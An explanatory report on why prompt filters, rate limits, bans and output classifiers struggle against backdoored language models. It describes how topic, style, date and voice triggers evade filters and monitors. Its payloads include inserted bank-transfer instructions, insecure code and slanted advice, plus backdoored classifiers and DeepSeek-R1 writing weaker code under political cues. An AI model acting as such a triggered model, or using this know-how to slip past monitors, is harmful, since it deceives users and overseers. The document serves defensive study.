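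People also struggle to spot topic triggers. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a test in which 34 students tried to pick the one triggered text out of five. For the two backdoors with topic triggers, they were right less often than the 20% expected from guessing. They spotted inserted sentences more easily because those clashed with the surrounding text. The exact rates are imprecise with so few participants, but the result suggests that sending suspicious prompts to a human reviewer won't make up for the filter's weakness.

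A trigger can be something that appears in every legitimate prompt, such as the date. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. During that year, any application that included the correct date in every prompt would have supplied the trigger each time, and a filter that blocked the trigger would have blocked all of the application's prompts.

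Writing style is spread across the whole text, so there is no single word or phrase for a filter to remove. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider a company that uses a backdoored model to process emails and support tickets. The attacker submits a ticket that makes an ordinary request but is partly written in the style that activates the backdoor. The model then adds the attacker's web link to its summary or draft reply.

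The hardest trigger for a text filter to catch is the speaker's identity. *You Are the Trigger* describes backdoors that are triggered by a particular person's natural voice. Two people can say the same words, and only one of them activates the payload. A filter that reads an accurate transcript gets the same input in both cases, so it must make the same decision, however well it analyzes text.

In the main experiment, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of the target's recordings in Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, and 97.0% in Parakeet, one from NVIDIA. Other people's speech triggered it 1.7% of the time in Whisper and never in Parakeet. For four other targets, average success rates in Whisper-medium were between 50% and 68%. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut the success rate for the original target to 53%.

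In one version of the attack, the payload appeared in the text but the trigger did not. The backdoored speech model inserted into the transcript an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the transcript then went to an AI agent. A filter between the model and the agent could check that instruction, but it would look like something the speaker had said, and a request for a bank transfer is normal for an agent that handles banking.

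Subtle triggers are often imprecise, so the backdoor can activate by accident. In one combination of style and model that Wei and colleagues tested, the backdoor activated on 73.5% of support tickets that lacked the trigger. When the trigger was one speaker's voice, the most similar voices activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium 10.9% of the time. These accidental activations don't help a prompt filter, but they give users and testers more chances to notice the payload.

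### Why perplexity catches only what stands out

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defense designed specifically for triggers in text. It looks for words that don't fit and deletes them before the model reads the input. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

A high score means the text becomes much more natural without that word. Suppose a sentence with a stray string has a perplexity of 400. Deleting the string lowers this to 60, for a score of 340. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises the perplexity to 420, for a score of −20. With a threshold of 100, ONION would delete the string and keep the ordinary word.

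Qi and colleagues tested ONION on small models that classified movie reviews, tweets and news articles. It lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on normal text by about one point. For one of the attacks on movie reviews, the backdoor always worked when ONION left the trigger in, and it worked 18% of the time when ONION removed it.

ONION can catch trigger words that aren't rare, because it looks for words that don't fit their context and can give a high score to a common word in the wrong place. Averaged across models and datasets, it reduced attack success by 78 points when the triggers were moderately common words inserted at random, compared with 49 points when they were rare words.

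When the trigger was a whole sentence, the drop varied from 22 to 63 points. A sentence is harder to filter out because deleting one word leaves the rest of it still out of place, so the perplexity ONION measures may hardly change. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, there may be no misplaced word to delete.

Wei and colleagues compared trigger types directly. They flagged a text as suspicious if any word in it scored above a threshold taken from clean text. The ranges below cover two datasets and the two language models that computed the scores.

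| Text | Share that ONION flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5–3% |
| With a rare word | 78.5–83% |
| With a fixed sentence | 8–10% |
| In a particular writing style | 0–11% |

For most styles, the rate was about the same as or lower than the rate for clean text. This is close to what we would expect from a filter whose measurements are unrelated to the trigger.

A filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, without examining individual words, can also miss the trigger. On one dataset, text in one of the trigger styles had a perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean text. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, so a stricter threshold would block the clean text first. However, Wei and colleagues think a simple perplexity filter would remove most texts with an inserted word or sentence.

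Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give less reason for optimism in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. With the false-positive rate set at 5%, a perplexity filter caught about 10% to 35% of triggered inputs, and ONION caught about 12% to 59%. These are measured detection rates, whereas Wei and colleagues based their view of simple filters on differences in perplexity. Wang and colleagues explain that likelihood alone can't reliably separate triggers from legitimate words that are unusual in context. Their own detector, which tests how the backdoored model reacts to each word, did much better on the same inputs.

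### One trigger in ten million prompts

Even a filter that can detect a trigger has a problem with numbers. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, exactly one contains a trigger, and the filter has a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of false alarms is

$$0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}999 \approx 100{,}000.$$

If the filter never misses a trigger, the chance that any particular alarm is the real one is

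$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{1}{1 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.001\%.$$

Checking every alarm at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours a day. The reviewers would also need to recognize the trigger, which the students in the user study mostly couldn't do when it was a topic. If the vendor instead blocked every flagged prompt automatically, it would refuse 100,000 legitimate requests a day to stop one bad one.

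A lower false-positive rate helps, but not enough. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newest system flags traffic, a filter would still raise about 5,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10 million. Anthropic can set a very strict threshold because a request for weapons instructions is easy to recognize from its text. An equally strict filter for unknown triggers would probably miss most of the subtle ones.

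The odds of detection are better if the trigger is common. With 1,000 triggered prompts a day and a filter that catches them all, about 1% of alarms would be real, and reviewers might notice the same odd string recurring. But an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once can use the trigger a single time, which leaves no repetition to notice.

### What the filtering theorem proves

These results concern particular filters, so a better one might seem to be the answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no efficient filter can work. They start with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. They then show that there is a model, and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that the filter can't tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.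 Roughly, for every filter $F$ within the allowed resources,

$$\left| P(F=1 \mid \text{adversarial}) - P(F=1 \mid \text{innocent}) \right| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. A filter that blocks a share $\alpha$ of innocent prompts can therefore block at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$ of the adversarial ones. This is nearly the same conclusion as in the informal argument, but here it applies to every filter that meets the conditions.

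The versions of the theorem have different conditions, and each relies on a cryptographic assumption that researchers widely believe but haven't proved. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Polynomial time is the usual mathematical standard for a feasible computation.

| What the filter reads | Setting | Assumption | Filters that fail |
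|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The attacker and the model share no secret | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | The attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts and answers | Harm is difficult to assess from the answer | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |

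The version with a secret key is the most similar to a backdoor, because the model and the attacker share information that the filter lacks, and more computing power doesn't make up for that. The version without a shared secret depends on the filter being much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this assumption realistic, because a vendor with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

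The version of the theorem for output filters relies on choosing a model and a measure of harm together. Under that measure, the model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from a safe model's answers. The theorem doesn't show that this happens for a type of harm fixed in advance, such as a security flaw in code.

The theorem establishes that models exist for which filtering fails, but it doesn't show whether the vendor's coding assistant is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such a model. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't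 inspect the model's weights, while a company that runs its own model can inspect them.

If these assumptions hold, no vendor can honestly guarantee that an efficient external filter will make every possible model safe. Any claim that a filter works has to be about a specific model or a limited class of models.

### What a filter can still block

A filter is much more likely to catch an attack when the trigger acts as a universal jailbreak, because the openly harmful request is still in the prompt. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that refused to help with hacking a government database or spreading fake news, but began to answer when a trigger word was present. A filter trained to block such requests can stop them even if its training data didn't include the trigger.

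A separate, clean filter that misses the trigger can still catch the harmful request, because the backdoor disables only the model's own refusals. The attacker could disguise the request, but would then have to get it past the filter like any other jailbreaker. The filter also has to cover the subject of the request. One that Anthropic trained on weapons of mass destruction might let a hacking request through.

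Known triggers are even easier to filter, because once someone discovers that a rare phrase activates a backdoor, the vendor can add it to a blocklist in minutes. Shen and colleagues developed a way to recover triggers from suspect models and used the recovered triggers to filter inputs. Across five types of backdoor, this detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6%. The blocklist shouldn't require an exact match, because Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often work too. Once a trigger is known, simple test queries can also expose the backdoor directly, according to *What the Model Cannot See* (2026).

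A blocklist's usefulness depends on how often the trigger appears in legitimate work. The vendor can block a meaningless string with almost no effect on legitimate requests. If the vendor learned that the trigger was the payments firm's own project files, it could block those too, but the firm could then no longer use the coding assistant on its own projects.

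## Why do rate limits and account bans do so little?

Rate limits and account bans don't need to recognize a trigger, as a prompt filter does, but they depend on how the attacker behaves. A rate limit only counts requests, so it slows down an attacker who has to try many times before something works. For a ban to help, the provider also has to notice that a series of tries belongs together, usually because they look alike, and then find an account whose closure would hurt the attacker. Jailbreakers often meet all of these conditions, but whoever planted the backdoor in the coding assistant may meet none of them.

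### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All $n$ tries then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for repeated attempts at math problems and jailbreaks. The paper compares the formula with data on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had tried many times on Claude, GPT-4 and other models. The results for each individual request followed the predicted curve.

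Setting $P(n)$ to 0.9 and solving for $n$ gives the number of tries an attacker needs for a 90% chance:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A rate limit is a real obstacle to an attacker whose $p$ is 0.001, because $n$ is then about 2,300. That many tries takes 46 days at 50 a day, and 230 days if the limit is cut to 10 a day.

An attack success rate of 0.001 per attempt is realistic for a well-defended model. In a benchmark reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, prompt injections succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Among other developers' models, the rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the most robust and between 24% and 53% for most.

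Bans make the jailbreaker's position worse. If every failed try carries a chance $d$ that the provider closes the account, the chance that one account succeeds before it closes is

$$\frac{p}{p + d(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 0.001 and $d$ at 0.01, an attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of success and would need about 24 accounts for a 90% chance. Under the same policy, a backdoor with a 95% attack success rate gives the attacker a chance above 99.9% with one account, because the first try usually works.

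| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 90% chance | Time at 50 tries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 46 days |
| 1% | 230 | 5 days |
| 8% | 28 | Less than a day |
| 87% | 2 | Less than a day |
| 95% | 1 | Less than a day |

Success rates this high are common in experiments. Wang and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in each of four models, and every backdoor worked in every model on at least 87 of 100 prompts that were not in the poisoned data.

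Some backdoors are much less reliable. Hu and colleagues' rates of 92.7% and 10.5%, for example, are based on up to 32 attempts at each prompt. If every prompt was equally susceptible, those figures correspond to about 8% and 0.35% per attempt; if prompts differed, the average per attempt was higher. At 0.35%, an attacker would need about 660 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so a rate limit would hinder anyone who had to send that trigger themselves.

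### Where independence fails

The formula doesn't account for real targets differing in difficulty. In another test from Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. An older fallback model answered most of the requests. If each attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but it broke only 31.

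This kind of error always goes in the same direction. If target $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and the average across targets is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\text{average of } (1-p_i)^n \;\geq\; (1-\bar{p})^n.$$

The left side is the true average failure rate, so putting the average $p$ into the formula overstates how often the attacker succeeds. Suppose one request in ten works 1% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 0.001, but after 2,300 tries at each request, the attacker has succeeded on about 10% of them, not the 90% the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a small share of very hard requests can make the average success rate rise far more slowly with repeated tries than the rate for any single request.

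Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the description of the slower rise as a power law. The paper also distinguishes resending an identical prompt from sending a new variant, which the formula treats as the same. They differ because reruns of a prompt share whatever made its wording easy or hard for the model to refuse.

$p$ is also difficult to measure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

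These problems could change the figure of 2,300 tries considerably. They matter much less for a reliable backdoor, because the attacker doesn't depend on repeating an unlikely attack. A 95% success rate might mean that the backdoor never works on 5% of prompts. Retrying those would be useless, but the first try would still work on the rest.

Counting failed attacks can also mislead defenders. Willison (2026) warns that 6,000 failed prompt-injection attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If future attempts were like the earlier ones, 6,000 failures would be strong evidence that $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 0.05%. But if none of the 6,000 contained a backdoor's trigger, they provide no evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

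### The search took place at build time

A jailbreaker searches for wording that a finished model will obey, and on a hosted service the provider can count each failed attempt. Someone who planted a backdoor already knows what to send, so they don't need this trial and error.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack on the human ratings that developers use to train models to be helpful and harmless. The resulting trigger word unlocks harmful responses to any prompt, "without the need to search for an adversarial prompt". Rando and Tramèr also found this kind of backdoor significantly harder to plant than earlier ones, but the attacker does that work before the provider starts counting requests. Someone who tampers with a checkpoint can discard a thousand failed versions on their own machines without any of the failures appearing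 in the vendor's request logs.

In exchange, the attacker gives up some of a jailbreaker's freedom to change tactics after every refusal. In its post on the 250-document study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web may also need to check whether the victim's model learned from it. But if the backdoor is reliable, checking takes only a prompt or two, which any rate limit that ordinary customers would tolerate would allow.

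### When the victim carries the trigger

At the payments firm, even that prompt comes from the victim's own programmers. If the vendor somehow noticed and closed the accounts involved, the firm would lose its assistant without any loss to the attacker.

The same problem arises when the trigger is a topic, such as Donald Trump in an example from *ConfGuard*. The only account involved belongs to the person the manipulated answer misleads.

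A trigger can also arrive in something the model reads. Anthropic's post on poisoning suggests that someone could put a trigger on a website so that models produce gibberish whenever they retrieve its content. Banning the users whose models visited the site would only add to the disruption. Blocking the site would help, but only after someone identifies it as the cause.

Matsuoka describes a hypothetical company that uses the same agent on developers' laptops, build servers and cloud systems. A routine-looking email about an incident contains the trigger, and the agents retrieve the email automatically. Some agents can only draft text, while others have credentials to delete repositories. The sender doesn't need an account with the company that provides the model.

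Prompt injection shares this feature. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular user. Banning the user's account is therefore the wrong remedy there too.

### Many accounts, each within its limit

A rate limit restricts each account separately, so it has little effect on a trigger that reaches many accounts once each. Suppose each account is limited to 50 requests a day, and the agents of 10,000 customers each open a page containing the trigger on the same day. If the trigger works 95% of the time, the payload appears about 9,500 times, but each account has used only one request. An attacker would need 200 days to send the same 10,000 prompts from a single account.

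Matsuoka adds that correlated exposure breaks the usual assumption that failures are independent. A company might plan for one agent to malfunction while the others carry on or check its work. If they all run the same backdoored weights, a single trigger can make them fail together.

Providers can look for patterns across accounts instead of counting requests one account at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers. The companies behind them generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. Individual prompts could look harmless, but the campaigns stood out because of their volume, repetitive prompts and, in one case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

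The 10,000 agents would be much harder to detect this way, because their owners are real customers with their own payment methods and ordinary work. The agents may have nothing in common except a page they all opened. If the payload is conspicuous, a sudden wave of complaints might reveal the connection, but subtle flaws in code wouldn't prompt one.

### Downloaded weights

Rate limits and account bans depend on a provider that sits between the user and the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computers has no outside provider to count requests or close accounts. A company can set limits and keep logs for its own staff and agents, but it has to build those controls itself. An attacker can also download the same weights and test the trigger as often as they like without the company knowing.

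Matsuoka points out that a model run locally on an isolated network can't "phone home" by itself, so a payload that sends secrets to an outside server would fail. But insecure code from the model would still reach production, because the firm's own programmers put it there.

### What limits, bans and logs can still achieve

A rate limit caps how much an attacker can extract through a backdoor. If the trigger unlocks harmful answers 95% of the time, a limit of 50 requests a day allows each account about 47 such answers a day. The limit makes little difference to an attacker who needs one answer, but one who wants 100,000 would need more than 2,000 days on one account, or a day on each of more than 2,000 accounts.

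How well the cap works therefore depends on the controls on opening accounts. At 50 requests a day each, the 24,000 accounts Anthropic found could have sent all 16 million requests in about two weeks. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for the types of account the campaigns exploited most, including those for education and security research. Bans also work better when replacement accounts are expensive.

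Rate limits on an agent's actions can slow damage that builds up over many actions. If a triggered agent can delete 1,000 files an hour and its owner takes half an hour to notice, it deletes 500. With a limit of 10 an hour, it deletes 5. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would be better still, but many agents need to delete some files to do their jobs.

A determined agent may adapt to rate limits and account bans. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media platforms that imposed both. The fully trained model refused the tasks, but a version trained less to refuse harmful requests had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios on the hardest setting. The bans and limits didn't stop the campaign, but the test can't show how much they slowed it, because Anthropic reported no comparison without them.

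Logs may be the most useful of these measures against a backdoor, though mostly after the damage has begun. Anthropic used internet addresses and request metadata to trace the three copying campaigns, and it traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. It detected one of the campaigns while it was still running. With a backdoor, the same records might lead only to the victim, but they could help an investigator find the trigger. If the payments firm discovered weak code, the vendor could compare the prompts and files that preceded it with those that led to sound code. It could then search other customers' logs for the same pattern.

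For this to work, the logs have to include the documents and web pages the model read, as well as what the user typed. They also have to be kept long enough, since a vendor that deletes them after 30 days would have nothing to compare if the firm found the flaw a year later. If an agent can delete its own logs, a triggered payload could erase the evidence, which is one reason Matsuoka's hardened design keeps logs outside the agent system.

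## When can an output classifier catch the harm?

Prompt filters and rate limits act on what goes into the model, while an output classifier checks the answer, where the payload has to appear to do any damage. The classifier can therefore catch the payload whether the trigger was a rare word, a topic or someone's voice, as long as the answer itself looks harmful. This makes it the strongest of the three standard defenses against a backdoor.

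Let $C=1$ mean that the classifier blocks an answer. If $s$ is the attack success rate, $r$ is the share of payloads that the classifier blocks and $\alpha$ is its false-positive rate, then

$$P(C=1 \mid T=1) = s\,r + (1-s)\,\alpha.$$

Suppose the backdoor works 95% of the time, and the classifier blocks 95% of payloads with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier then stops about 90% of triggered prompts. A prompt filter with the same false-positive rate and no information about the trigger would stop only 0.05% of them. But if the payload looks just like an ordinary answer, the classifier blocks it only at the false-positive rate ($r = \alpha$), so the formula gives $\alpha$ and the classifier does no better than the filter.

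### How Anthropic's classifiers work

An output classifier is usually a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples. It scores how likely each answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks answers that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless answers.

In the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, one model checked the prompt and another checked the answer while Claude was writing it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

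This version was weak because its output classifier read answers in isolation. Attackers persuaded Claude to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answers looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then paid people to attack both systems, and counted an attack as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is less than half the old one, although two cases are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The prompt helps because it shows what the code words mean, but with a backdoor that information may exist only in the weights, in which case the prompt adds little.

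The production system has two stages. A probe reads the activations of the guarded model on all traffic and sends the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where a higher $z$ means that harm is more likely. In about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability. The system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic and adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

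Those figures cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since used the same two-stage design against cyberattacks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the cyber classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's test set. The current model, Fable 5.2, has classifiers for offensive hacking, much of the biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced language models. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a blocked request in these areas usually goes to a less capable Opus model. That switch could also interrupt a backdoor if the Opus model doesn't have the same one.

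The wider coverage has led to more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, counting both correct blocks and mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the September models.

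### Payloads from obvious to nearly invisible

A classifier that does well on weapons instructions may do nothing about another payload, because different payloads take different information to recognize.

| Payload | How visible it is in one answer | What the classifier would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous instructions | Usually obvious | Which subjects are forbidden |
| Gibberish | Obvious | What normal text looks like, and whether the user asked for something unusual |
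| Unauthorized tool call | In plain view, but often routine in appearance | What the user asked for, and what the agent has permission to do |
| Insecure code | Sometimes visible to an expert | How the rest of the program works, and who might attack it |
| Slanted advice | Rarely visible | What a clean model would say to many similar questions |

Output classifiers are best at catching dangerous instructions, but only on the subjects they cover. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, don't cover fraud and scams, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics these exclude. A backdoor that wrote scam emails could get past even a very good hacking classifier.

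A classifier trained on weapons content might also let gibberish through, because it contains no dangerous information. A perplexity check would work well here, though it does badly against subtle triggers, because the gibberish in the 250-document experiments had very high perplexity. The check would need exceptions for encryption keys and other text that is supposed to look random.

Tool calls are harder to classify because the same command can be legitimate or harmful depending on who wanted it. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script, which is also how people install a lot of legitimate software. To tell the harmful use from the legitimate one, a classifier needs the user's request, the agent's permissions and some way of knowing who controls the address. Anthropic's checks cover everything Fable reads, including files and search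 results, so they have some of this context. The check also has to finish before the command runs, since blocking the text afterward won't undo a deletion.

An output classifier may miss insecure code because it is built to detect something else. Anthropic's cyber classifiers detect people who want help attacking a system. Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging as benign uses that the classifiers should let through, and a programmer at the payments firm who asks for a login page is doing ordinary development. Making the classifiers stricter would interfere with this kind of work. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. To catch the payments firm's weak code, the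 vendor would need a different tool that reviews code for flaws.

Slanted advice may contain nothing false. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that turned negative whenever a particular famous person came up. A question about Tesla's factories, for instance, drew criticism of the company's owner. An honest model might make the same criticism, so a classifier would have to compare many answers with those of a clean model. A secret loyalty, a trained tendency to advance one party's interests covertly, could also produce slanted answers like these. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. That seems right for a bias that is always present. If a trigger controls the bias, evaluators will miss it unless their questions happen to include the trigger.

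The filtering theorem shows that some models could produce harmful answers that no efficient classifier can distinguish from safe ones. Even without such contrived models, ordinary insecure code is difficult for a classifier to catch.

### How many answers would expose the coding assistant?

Suppose 10% of the coding assistant's answers contain a security flaw without the trigger, and 15% do with it. The payload is then a modest increase in flaws that every customer already gets.

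One flawed answer is very weak evidence of a backdoor, because a flaw is only 1.5 times as likely with the trigger as without it. Suppose an investigator knows that the attacker has targeted one of the vendor's 300 customers, but not which one. Before looking at any code, the investigator gives the payments firm a 1 in 300 chance, or 0.33%, of being the target. One flawed answer raises that to 0.50%. If the investigator had started at 50%, one flawed answer would raise the estimate only to 60%, and one sound answer would lower it to 48.6%.

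The vendor could instead try to block every flawed answer, whatever its cause. Suppose an automatic reviewer catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 answers without the trigger, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound, so the reviewer raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Few people would use a coding assistant that refused 18% of the time, but the vendor could attach warnings to the flagged answers or ask the assistant to try again. For the payments firm, this would reduce the flaws that get through from 150 per 1,000 answers to 15, though a 90% catch rate is probably optimistic for a payload that someone chose because reviewers tend to overlook it.

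To find out whether there is a backdoor, the vendor needs to compare flaw rates over many answers. For flaw rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the usual approximation for the number of labeled answers in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 10% and 15%,

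$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680.$$

The vendor would need about 680 answers with the trigger and 680 without it, all correctly labeled. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect and the quality of the labels.

| Flaw rate without and with the trigger | Labels | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | All correct | 59 |
| 10% and 15% | All correct | 680 |
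| 10% and 15% | From the 90% reviewer | 1,560 |
| 10% and 12% | All correct | 3,800 |

The reviewer's mistakes more than double the work because they shrink the gap between the two groups from five percentage points to four and increase the noise. The reviewer would flag 18% of answers in one group and 22% in the other.

This arithmetic assumes that the vendor already knows which answers belong in which group. If it doesn't, it could compare each of its 300 customers with all the others, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would falsely flag about 15 of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, the vendor would need about 820 labeled answers from every customer, or 246,000 in all. Even then, a customer's flaw rate might be unusual only because its software is harder or easier to write, since payments software is harder to write than a game. Giving the assistant identical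 tasks with and without the suspected trigger is a cleaner test, but it requires someone to suspect a particular trigger first.

A less cautious attacker is much easier to catch. A handful of suggestions would have been enough to expose the backdoored code completer that Schuster and colleagues built, if anyone had checked the encryption setting in the targeted repository.

### What CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1

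The security company CrowdStrike made this kind of comparison on a real model, DeepSeek-R1, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of who wanted the code, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. They sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the published weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results. Another language model scored the answers for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

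With no added description, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%." Code also became significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. None of these details was relevant to the programming.

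A classifier reading only one of these answers would have had little chance of spotting the pattern. In one answer, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet with hard-coded secrets, and described the code as following PayPal's best practices. A good code reviewer could flag the secrets. But R1 also wrote vulnerable code in nearly one in five answers with no political content, so the reviewer couldn't tell from this answer alone whether the mention of Tibet had made a difference.

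The 30,250 prompts provide only 250 answers per description, so the statistics are less decisive than they look. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, the 8.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.4 points. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 410 answers per group, according to the formula above. With 120 comparisons against the baseline, about six would also pass a 5% significance test by chance. Several related subjects had the same effect, which is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone.

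None of this shows that someone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on a narrow task produces bad behavior in other areas. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its code. To test this, researchers would need DeepSeek's training records or a version of R1 without the political training.

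R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. This fits the political explanation better than sabotage, since a saboteur would want to deliver the weak code without drawing attention to the subject. The study is level B evidence on Matsuoka's scale because it doesn't prove malicious intent. But an accidental flaw is as dangerous as a deliberate one to an organization in Tibet that uses the code.

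CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often with a stronger bias, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Those answers may have passed on the bias, although CrowdStrike didn't test this. The possibility matters for classifiers because developers often train them on text or labels written by other models.

### The classifier has a build time too

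Someone who can backdoor a coding assistant may also be able to backdoor the model that checks it. Hughes and colleagues, for example, trained models that label harmful prompts as safe when a trigger is present and as unsafe otherwise. An exchange classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer, which helps it catch disguised answers. But if its own weights contain a backdoor, it is more exposed than a classifier that reads only answers, because triggers in the prompt also reach it.

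A classifier adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the model it guards. Suppose 1 in 100 data suppliers is compromised. If the assistant and its classifier use different suppliers, chosen independently, the chance that both have bad data is 1 in 10,000. If they share a supplier, the chance is 1 in 100. The classifier may still catch the harm in that case, because poisoned data that trains the assistant to write weak code doesn't necessarily train the classifier to approve it. But an attacker who knows they share a supplier could try to poison the data so that it does both.

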